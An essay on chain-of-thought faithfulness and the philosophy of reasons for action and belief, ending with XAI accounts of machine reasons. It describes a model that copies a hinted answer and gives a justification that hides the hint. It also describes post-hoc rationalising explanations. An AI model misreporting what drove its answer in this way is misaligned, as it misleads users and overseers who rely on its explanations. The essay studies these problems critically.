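# Whether a reasoning system's justifications can be read from its internal computations

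## What is being asked when we ask for a machine's reasons?

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can produce a justification for almost any answer. Machine learning researchers ask whether the justification accurately describes what caused the answer inside the network, a property they call faithfulness. Others, in mechanistic interpretability, try to trace the cause directly by inspecting and altering the network's internal computation. The underlying question is older than the technology, since philosophers already distinguished the reasons that support an action from the reasons for which someone performs it.

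### Reasons, causes and justifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a Chancellor (finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. But she is corrupt, and her motive is that the tax will benefit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. Suppose she then tells parliament that she is acting to improve children's health.

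The effect on obesity is a normative reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of a conclusion or action whether or not anyone acts on it. The benefit to the husband's company is the Chancellor's motivating reason, the consideration she acted on. Her speech is a stated justification. Its claims about obesity may be true, and the tax may be good policy, but the speech is wrong about why she introduced it. An honest Chancellor could give the same speech word for word and be right, because the effect on obesity would be her motivating reason as well as a normative one.

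A cause is broader than a reason. It is any event or state that, if changed with other things equal, would have changed the outcome. The Chancellor's appointment to her post is a cause of the tax, but nobody would call it her reason. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity cannot be a normative reason for killing her, not even a bad one. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Philosophers who separate the two call this fact an explanatory reason. Iago's lies are an earlier cause and play no part in Othello's deliberation. Philosophers disagree about whether a motivating reason must also be a cause of the action, as Donald Davidson argued in 1963.

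All of these terms come from the study of people. To apply them to a language model, we need some idea of what happens when the model answers a question.

### How a language model produces an answer

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the process to completing a torn script. The script contains a person's question to an AI assistant, but the assistant's reply is missing. A machine that predicts the next word of any text can fill in the reply by predicting a word, adding it to the end of the script, and repeating this with the longer script until the reply is complete.

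A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, it might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". A forward pass is one run from the input text to these probabilities.

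Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole procedure in one line. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the network, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end of the sequence. Each application of M can do only a limited amount of work, because the network has a fixed number of layers. A problem that needs more steps than that has to spread over several passes, and the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next is the sequence of tokens. (Working systems do store some earlier results to save time, but the store contains nothing that the network could not recompute from the tokens.)

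This is why it helps a model to write out a "chain of thought" before it answers. The sequence began in 2022 as a prompting technique, in which users asked the model to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to produce it unprompted. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. Such a person would write down intermediate results for later use, leave out much of the mental arithmetic in between, and might well use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

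Some experimental models work differently. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines two of them, COCONUT and CODI. Before returning to text, these models spend several steps feeding an internal state back into the network in place of a written token, so there is no chain of thought to read for those steps.

### What people call the model's reasoning

"The model's reasoning" can mean the computation inside the forward passes, the chain of thought, or an explanation that a user asks for after the model answers. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

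The model's computation is arithmetic on activations. It produces every token the model emits, including those in any justification, and reading it takes special tools.

The chain of thought is an output of some passes and an input to later ones, so it can have a causal role in the answer, but that does not make it an explanation of the answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number follows from all the earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program that computes the sequence one number at a time needs the 14 to reach the 42. Yet the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 does not contain the rule, and a reader could only guess at it. A variant of the program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead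 any other reader. The example shows that a text can help produce an answer without explaining it, but not that the chains of thought of actual language models are like that. For that claim, Levy and colleagues rely on experiments by others, which need to be examined separately. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought that belongs to the computation from chain of thought that rationalizes an answer the model had already reached.

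When a model is asked to explain an earlier answer, it generates the explanation through new forward passes over the conversation so far. The information available to those passes depends partly on how the developer has built the product. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, illustrates a conversation in which the system discards the chain of thought after each turn and keeps only the questions and answers. A model asked to explain itself then has to work from its answer, without the steps that led to it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding guide for Claude, describes recent models that keep the earlier chains in context by default and some older ones that drop them.

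Users often see a separate text instead of the chain of thought. Neither company shows the raw chain of thought, but both offer summaries, and Anthropic's are written by a different model. Even specialists can fail to distinguish the two. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck discusses the company's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and tells readers curious about the method to look at the chain of thought, which OpenAI had released. The magazine adds that the release was a rewritten summary, which two human experts had prepared with another OpenAI model. Such a summary can misrepresent the chain of thought even if the chain accurately records the computation.

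Researchers also disagree about which of these things counts as reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that the internal states are the reasoning and that the written text is a partial interface to them. Wang also takes seriously the possibility that writing steps helps mostly because it adds computation, and hardly at all because of what the steps contain. However, Wang allows that the text can become important again where a task forces the answer to depend on explicit written steps.

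### Faithful, plausible and sound

The standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about systems that process language. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the process behind the model's output. Researchers still use this distinction, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines plausibility slightly differently, as coherence with human reasoning, and gives the example of a model that solves 2x + 5 = 15 and gives the steps. The steps can be convincing without showing how the network arrived at 5.

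Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the program's explanation to be the actual basis for its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case, because the judge now has false confidence about a matter with legal consequences. Researchers often make the same mistake. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

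Faithfulness also differs from soundness, which is whether the stated considerations support the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that a correct argument for the right answer doesn't show how a model decided, because the argument would be correct however the model decided.

A problem used by Barez and colleagues shows the difference. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The usual solution uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The triangle's area is also 30, in square centimetres (½ × 5 × 12), so a model that wrongly applied the area formula would still give the correct perimeter. The last row of the table follows a variation by Barez and colleagues, in which the prompt includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The other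 rows are imaginary.

| How the model got its number | What it wrote | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the third side and added | Pythagoras, then 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Halved the product of the legs | Pythagoras, then 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | Yes | No |
| Halved the product of the legs | "Half of 5 × 12 is 30, so the perimeter is 30" | No | Yes |
| Copied 32 from the hint | Pythagoras, then 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, with no mention of the hint | No | No |

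The model in the second row is in the Chancellor's position. Its justification is sound, but it isn't why the model gave the answer. A user who checked only the mathematics would find nothing wrong. Testing the model on a triangle with legs of 6 and 8 would not help either, because that triangle's area and perimeter are also equal (both 24). With legs of 3 and 4, the model would answer 6, but the perimeter is 12. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has this sort of risk in mind when she tells Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason". The third row shows why an unsound justification can still be useful. Anyone who read it would spot the error at once and know not to trust the model with other triangles.

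Barez and colleagues, by contrast, call a chain of thought faithful only if it is procedurally correct and also accurately reflects the model's decision process, so the third row does not meet their definition. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense is more useful for asking what a model's reasons were, because it lets an accurate report of a bad process count as faithful.

### Two questions in one

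Asking whether a machine's justifications can be read from its internal computations combines two questions. One is whether the stated justification matches the computation, which is a question about the accuracy of a report. Researchers can study this by experiment, for instance by changing the hint in the triangle problem and seeing whether the answer changes while the justification doesn't mention the hint. They have also proposed several formal measures of this accuracy.

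The other question is whether complete knowledge of the computation would show what the reason was. This question can arise without any report from the model. Suppose a researcher has traced every step by which the model in the second row multiplied 5 by 12 and halved the result. The trace explains why the output was 30, but it may still be unclear whether the network mistook a question about perimeter for one about area, or acted on no consideration at all and the word "triangle" simply triggered a routine that had often worked in training.

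More experiments of the same kind may not remove the difficulty. Millière and Buckner discuss how to show that a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A researcher trains a simple classifier to detect this from the activations, then removes the information and checks whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. If both tests succeed, the activations carry the information and the model uses it. In their view, this still doesn't show that the activations represent the subject's number in the sense in which a representation can be correct or mistaken. Showing that requires a theory of what the internal state has the function of representing, usually one that appeals to its training history. This matters here because a reason is a consideration with content, such as that the tax will reduce obesity.

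The answers to the two questions may differ. In the case of the false hint, the justification does not match the computation, but a researcher who traced the 32 back to the hint could fairly claim to know what the answer rested on. Conversely, a justification might pass every available test of accuracy while philosophers still disagreed about whether the network had a reason or only a cause. Some of them hold that reasoning requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and others require much less. The two questions are still connected, because judging whether a justification matches a computation requires describing the computation in terms that a justification could share. Jacovi and Goldberg were already asking in 2020 what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare one such process with another.

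## When is a consideration the reason for which a conclusion was reached?

The corrupt Chancellor presumably knew that her tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, and she may even have been pleased about it. If so, she had a good reason to introduce the tax but did not introduce it for that reason. Donald Davidson argued that an available reason becomes a person's actual reason by causing what they do. In much of the later debate, about beliefs as well as actions, philosophers try to refine this answer or avoid it.

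### Davidson's argument

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons for action could not cause anything. Davidson challenged this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. His want is a "pro attitude", Davidson's term for anything from a moral principle to a passing urge. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action. Suppose the light also alerts a prowler the man didn't know about. For Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action under two descriptions. The primary reason explains why the man flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, since he had no idea he was doing so.

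A person can have a primary reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. For example, a man might want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, but exercise only because his friends do. In another of Davidson's examples, a person poisoning Charles wants to spare him pain but also wants him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one caused it.

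To give the man's reason, we must be able to say that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight. Davidson's last step is to read this "because" causally, so that the primary reason for an action is its cause. In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) observes that the main argument for this step is the lack of any real alternative. We already understand the causal "because", as when a plate breaks because it had a crack. A non-causal "because" that still means more than "and" would need its own explanation.

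Davidson called explanations of this kind "rationalizations", meaning that they show what the agent saw in the action. He did not mean that the agent made up an excuse afterwards, as the word usually suggests.

### Making sense of an action without causes

Davidson's opponents thought that giving someone's reason makes the action intelligible, and that this is different from finding its cause. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, counts Elizabeth Anscombe, Gilbert Ryle and A. I. Melden among them. Anscombe held that one kind of "why?" question about an action is a request for an explanation that also justifies the action, and she denied that such an explanation is causal. Melden's example was a driver who raises an arm before a turn. We understand the movement once we learn that it was a signal, because we can then see it in the context of rules and conventions.

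Davidson agreed that the new description helps. But a driver approaching a turn might know that he ought to signal, and know how to do it, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. The setting would be the same as if he were signalling. Calling the movement a signal therefore explains it only if we already assume that he made it in order to signal, and this relation between a reason and an action is what needs analysing.

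Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason for an action is not logically distinct from the action. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true as a matter of logic, but A still caused B. Another objection, from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, was that causes involve general laws, while no law connects threats with what threatened people do. Davidson pointed out that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use quite different concepts, which for actions might be neurological or chemical.

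Jonathan Dancy, a later non-causalist, starts from mistaken beliefs. Stout illustrates Dancy's view with a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes, thinking that 90 have passed. For Dancy, the referee acted because 90 minutes had passed, as he believed, and this explanation can be correct even though they had not. A causal explanation could not be correct if what it cites is false, because something that is not the case cannot cause anything. Stout finds Dancy's view extraordinary, since a true explanation has to cite truths. But he agrees that the referee's reason was not a fact about the referee's own mind, because the rule tells referees to stop play when 90 minutes have passed, not when they believe that 90 minutes have passed.

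This does count against Davidson's formulation, which identified a reason with a pair of mental states. That is now a minority position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs. The causal claim can still hold, because his belief can cause the killing without being his reason for it. Stout suggests another way to keep causation, which is to compare reasons with distance. The distance between two bodies helps to determine the gravitational force between them, so it belongs in the causal explanation even though it does not pull them together. Stout also thinks that Ryle and Melden may have been rejecting only a narrow model of causation that requires motives to be events.

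Both of the poisoner's motives make the poisoning intelligible, so non-causalists still need something other than intelligibility to explain which one the poisoner acted on.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself raised the most serious problem for the causal theory in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do this. This belief and this want so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. He had a primary reason for loosening it, and that reason caused him to do so, but he did not do it intentionally, let alone for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

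Some deviant chains are easier to exclude. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that the bullet would hit the victim, and it did not, so he did not kill the victim intentionally. Armstrong's condition does not exclude the climber's case, because there the deviation occurs inside the climber, between the want and the movement of his hand. Requiring that the belief and the want first make him want to loosen his hold at that moment does not help either, because that second want might arise in some deviant way or might itself unnerve him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the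 reasons for it.

Causation by a primary reason is therefore not sufficient for acting for that reason, though it may still be necessary. Speaks describes two responses. The modest one says that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way" and leaves much of the rest to empirical science. The more ambitious one requires that the attitudes continue to guide simple movements and that more complex actions come about according to a plan. The climber's loss of grip does not meet the first requirement, because his want sets it off but does not guide it.

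Speaks asks whether the modest response leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' is. The response does leave part of the word's meaning unexplained, but the causal theory still gives the right result for the Chancellor and the man who exercises with his friends. It fails only in cases where the causal chain is odd, which makes it better than a theory that explains neither kind of case.

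### Holding a belief for a reason

Reaching a conclusion usually means forming a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Epistemologists generally think that a justified belief must be based on a good reason, and that merely having a good reason is not enough. A juror might understand a conclusive case for the defendant's guilt yet believe the defendant is guilty only because of a dream. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon who leaves all of a person's beliefs true and all her evidence adequate, but "crosses the wires" so that each belief rests on something that fails to justify it. The victim might also be mistaken about what each belief rests on.

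The reason for which someone holds a belief now may differ from the reason for which she first reached it. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten how they learned it. Some causal theorists hold that a reason must sustain the belief, so they have to find something that supports the belief about tigers now. Others let a reason count if it produced the belief, even if nobody remembers it.

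Deviant causal chains are also a problem for causal accounts of basing. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia is part of the cause of his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence that his leg hurts. Kevin McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes as bases. Roughly, a direct cause is one that would still make a difference to the belief if all other relevant events were held fixed. The belief about Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the accident, so it does not count as a basis.

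McCain's requirement that the cause be direct has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose that Sally infers q from p, and then infers t from q. Her belief in p is not a direct cause of her belief in t, so McCain has to say that t depends on p without being based on it. Direct causation is probably not enough either. John Turri describes a man named Wilt who believes that his lettuce has wilted. Through a malfunction in his brain, with no other thought in between, this belief causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The wilted lettuce is surely not his reason for believing this. Turri proposes that the causing must manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern, which a malfunction does not do.

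All of these repairs keep the idea that a reason must be a cause. Keith Lehrer challenges that idea with the case of a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer consults the cards, in which he has absolute faith, and they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion, which he recognizes as correct. But he wants so badly to believe that the killer in all eight cases has been found that the argument could never have convinced him, and only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thinks the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge requires basing, the lawyer's belief must be based on an argument that does not cause it.

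Marshall Swain tried to accommodate this with a counterfactual account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it or would have caused it had the actual causes been absent. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, his desire to think the client guilty could not be influencing him, because it would have prevented the belief. Without that desire, he would have been convinced by the argument, so on Swain's account the argument is one of his reasons.

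Joseph Tolliver replied to Swain with a counterexample. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But she also knows how to calculate length from period. If she had never measured the length and had still held both beliefs, Tolliver argues, the belief about the period would have caused the belief about the length. Swain's account therefore implies that each belief is based on the other.

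Doxastic accounts instead hold that believing something to be a good reason for a belief is enough to base the belief on it. They handle the lawyer's case easily because he recognises that the argument is a good one. The standard counterexample is Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this. It seems implausible that all those other beliefs, including those about the weather or his own shoe size, are now based on his belief in God. Believing that something is a good reason may not be necessary for basing either, since young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of a good reason.

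Keith Allen Korcz combines the causal and doxastic accounts. On his view, either suitable causation or a suitable belief about the reason is enough. To handle the Ezekiel case, he requires the belief about the reason to arise from the reason and the belief it is meant to support, not from a cult leader's word. Critics call the combination ad hoc. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) mentions two further accounts. On one, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On the other, basing depends on what the person would say to defend the belief.

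These alternatives seem less attractive in the Chancellor's case. She may sincerely think that the effect on obesity is a good reason for the tax, and she cites it in the tax's defence. If either fact were enough to make it her reason, she could hardly be wrong or dishonest about why she acted. The main case against requiring a cause therefore depends on Lehrer's intuition about the lawyer. Alvin Goldman denies that someone who believes only because of the cards knows that the client is innocent. If Goldman is right, the lawyer is like the juror with the dream, and the main case against requiring a cause fails.

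### The taking condition

Inference is the kind of basing in which one belief rests on others. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The person draws this conclusion quickly and with little attention, but is aware of drawing it.

Boghossian contrasts inference with mere association. A habitual depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. Even if the causation is direct, he has not inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian explains that this is because the depressive does not take the first thought to support the second. He proposes a "taking condition" on inference, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion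 and to draw the conclusion because of this.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends a similar condition and traces it to the logician Gottlob Frege. He argues that we hold people responsible for their inferences and criticise hasty or biased ones, whereas misreading the emotion on a face is more like an optical illusion. A natural explanation is that an inference reflects the thinker's own view of the evidence, while we read faces through a lower-level process that is opaque to us.

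The threat to the taking condition comes from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to one another.

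In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks it to grant this as a further premise, C. The Tortoise does, but points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, unless it also granted a premise D, that Z must be true if A, B and C are. The same thing happens with each premise Achilles adds. Adding premises never gets the Tortoise to Z, because drawing a conclusion is different from accepting another premise.

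If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, it seems the thinker would have to combine that belief with the premises to reach the conclusion. But combining them seems to be another inference, which needs another such belief, and so on. A second regress concerns justification. A belief that the premises support the conclusion can help to justify an inference only if it is itself justified, and if its justification always comes from inference, no inference could be the first.

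Boghossian recognised both problems, and Smithies describes how his answers developed in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. To stop the regress of justification, Boghossian suggested that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that can justify beliefs but needs no justification of its own. To stop the other regress, he compared the thinker with a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. In his view, the intention controls the stroke without any reasoning in between. Smithies objects that the player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and that this belief combines with the conditional intention just as premises combine in an inference, however fast it happens.

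Valaris also gives a case that challenges the view that takings are intuitions. Tom believes that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and that people with the mark soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. By coincidence, the spots are a symptom of a fatal disease. It seems to Tom that the spots are evidence that Bob will die soon, and they are, but his conclusion is still unjustified. Valaris infers that takings must be open to rational criticism, as beliefs are. But if a taking needs justification, the regress that intuitions were meant to stop may return.

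Boghossian also suggested that reasoning consists in following rules, and that rule-following is a basic capacity that can't be analysed further. Valaris keeps the taking condition but rejects the rules, because a rule of reasoning is about what thinkers may believe given their other beliefs, whereas someone who concludes that Socrates is mortal is thinking about Socrates rather than their own beliefs. He proposes that we reason by ruling out ways the world might be. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, gives the simplest response to the difficulties, which is to drop the taking condition.

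### Inference without taking

Smithies argues that the taking condition is unnecessary, even if it can be made coherent. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She knows that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she knows it except by inference, but she presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Adults also infer without reflecting. Someone might go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. Boghossian conceded in a 2018 paper that there seems to be no taking state in quick cases like the wet streets. According to Smithies, Boghossian's answer is that the taking is tacit. Smithies allows that adults usually have a disposition to believe that their premises support their conclusions, but denies that this disposition has to guide the inference, since we sometimes believe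 that the premises support the conclusion only because we find ourselves ready to draw it.

Smithies thinks the argument from responsibility proves too much. We don't praise or blame toddlers for their actions either, but they still act for reasons, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream because she likes it. The taking condition also fails to separate inference from association, because the taking can enter into a deviant chain like any other mental state. Suppose the depressive takes his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this taking causes him, by mere association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. That would not be an inference. It still would not be one if the association led him instead to believe that the world is full of suffering, although the taking condition would then seem to be met.

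Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, argues that the taking condition is appealing because it seems to explain a relative of Moore's paradox. Moore's paradox is the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It is similarly odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." This second oddity shows at most that it is irrational to infer a conclusion while denying that the premises support it, and a toddler who has no view on whether they support it is not denying that they do.

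*Inferential Transitions*, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, offers a more constructive proposal, an account of inference that psychologists could use. It describes a "bare inferential transition" from one thought to another. Both thoughts must have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do and pictures do not. The transition must follow a rule that is built into the mind's architecture and applies to the thoughts because of their structure, and nothing else may intervene to bring the transition about. A typical rule is modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". A rule is built in when thoughts that fit its first part lead to a thought that fits its second part, unless something such as a memory limit or brain damage interferes. The thinker does not have to represent the rule, so it never becomes a premise, and Carroll's regress does not start.

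Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that such transitions occur. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, masked before and after so that they did not consciously see it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q should have worked in both directions, whereas modus ponens only allows the inference from p to q. The result is good evidence that people can apply modus ponens without awareness, though it concerns only this one very simple rule.

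Inferences and associations also differ in what changes them. Someone who learned that bananas were really red, and that everyone had been playing a prank, would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Their association between bananas and yellow would remain, fading only through repeated experience of one without the other. This gives the distinction some empirical content that the taking condition lacks.

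On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the built-in rules respond to logical structure, so they do not by themselves lead from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". That step is an inference only if the person also uses the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. Otherwise it is an association that happens to be correct. They also allow that a logician might reject modus ponens in theory while her mind goes on applying it. They therefore add a "rich" transition, which the person is disposed to endorse by thinking "this, therefore that". They hold that a bare transition already involves implicit taking, but only a rich one involves explicit taking. They leave open whether either kind passes justification from premises to conclusion, which was what Boghossian and Valaris most wanted to explain.

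### What a genuine reason seems to require

The accounts that have held up best suggest that a consideration was someone's reason for a conclusion if it influenced the conclusion by the right causal route and because of its content.

Non-causalists such as Dancy, and those who accept Lehrer's verdict on the lawyer, dispute that causal influence is required. Causal influence is also hard to detect, because removing a consideration that influenced a conclusion may leave the conclusion unchanged. A table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre might stay up if either the corner legs or the central leg were removed, although all five are holding it up. Similarly, if each of the poisoner's motives was strong enough alone, removing one would change nothing, and both could still be reasons for the poisoning.

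Almost all causal theorists accept, because of the cases of the climber and Sylvia, that a consideration must cause a conclusion in the right way to be the reason for it. They disagree about what the right way is. McCain says the causation must be direct, Turri says it must involve the exercise of a cognitive trait, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it must follow a built-in rule. Smithies suspects that no analysis in more basic terms will succeed and that we may have to treat inference as primitive.

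The condition about content needs care, because content can matter in the wrong way. The climber's thought unnerves him because it is about letting a man go, and the depressive's gloomy thought is a response to the thought of having fun. The content should have its effect through its bearing on what follows, as the rain bears on the state of the streets, and this is missing in both cases. The main dispute is over whether the thinker must appreciate that bearing. Boghossian and Valaris hold that anyone who infers must. Smithies holds that it is enough for one belief to rest on another in the right way, so the toddler who hears the door has a reason to think that her father is home. Boghossian must either deny that she infers it or credit her with some tacit grasp of why the sound matters.

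## Can a neural network have reasons, or only causes?

Smithies and Boghossian disagree about whether the toddler must grasp why the sound of the door matters, but neither doubts that she has thoughts. Whether a neural network has thoughts is itself disputed. Much of the recent debate concerns systems simpler than chatbots, such as networks that rank job applicants or predict which prisoners will reoffend. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build tools that estimate how much each input contributed to such a system's output. Philosophers disagree about whether these tools can show the system's reasons or only the causes of its output.

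### The case for machine reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a human resources manager, Herbert, who fills a senior post with advice from an AI system. Herbert puts an applicant named April among the best three because she has excellent grades from Yale, more relevant experience than most and a useful foreign language. The system ranks her lower. April is a Black woman, and the system may be biased against Black women. Or it may have found a pattern that Herbert missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without an explanation, so his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. If the system is biased and he follows its advice, he will know that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her,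 so Baum and colleagues argue that he is not responsible for the discrimination. If he knew the system's reason, he could weigh it against his own, as he would with a colleague's.

Philosophers often add that a motivating reason must favour the action in the agent's eyes. Baum and colleagues interpret "in the agent's eyes" functionally, so it does not require awareness. On their account, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that played a certain role in determining its output. The information may be false, as a person's motivating reasons may be, but it must have contributed to the output. They add that this does not yet commit them to saying that the system reasons in any full sense.

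Like Davidson's, the account requires a reason to make a difference, but it leaves open what role the information must play. Suppose the system marks April down for her postcode only because people from that area had poor ratings in the company's old records. Herbert would want to know this. But the cases of the climber and Sylvia show that a thought can make a difference without being anyone's reason for what follows, and the account needs a way to distinguish the postcode from that kind of cause.

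In a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems perform well. They now argue that explanations in terms of a system's reasons can be genuine descriptions of what drives its outputs, not just convenient fictions, according to the programme for a Utrecht University workshop, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). Good performance gives this some support, since a system that keeps picking good candidates must be responding to something connected with being a good candidate. That something could still be a proxy, like the postcode.

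Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sets a lower standard than describing what drives the output. Zerilli relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect one of the best few moves. Zerilli does not claim that machines literally have beliefs, but does not treat "belief" as a mere metaphor either. Something in the machine counts as the analogue of a belief if it plays the same role in interpreting the machine's behaviour as beliefs play in interpreting ours.

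Zerilli gives the example of a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. Its "beliefs" include those facts and the generalisations it learned in training. One generalisation might be that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. With a few such rules, anyone could predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk. The rules would also help people judge whether the network's decisions are justified. If a tool treated Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the score in court without knowing anything else about the network.

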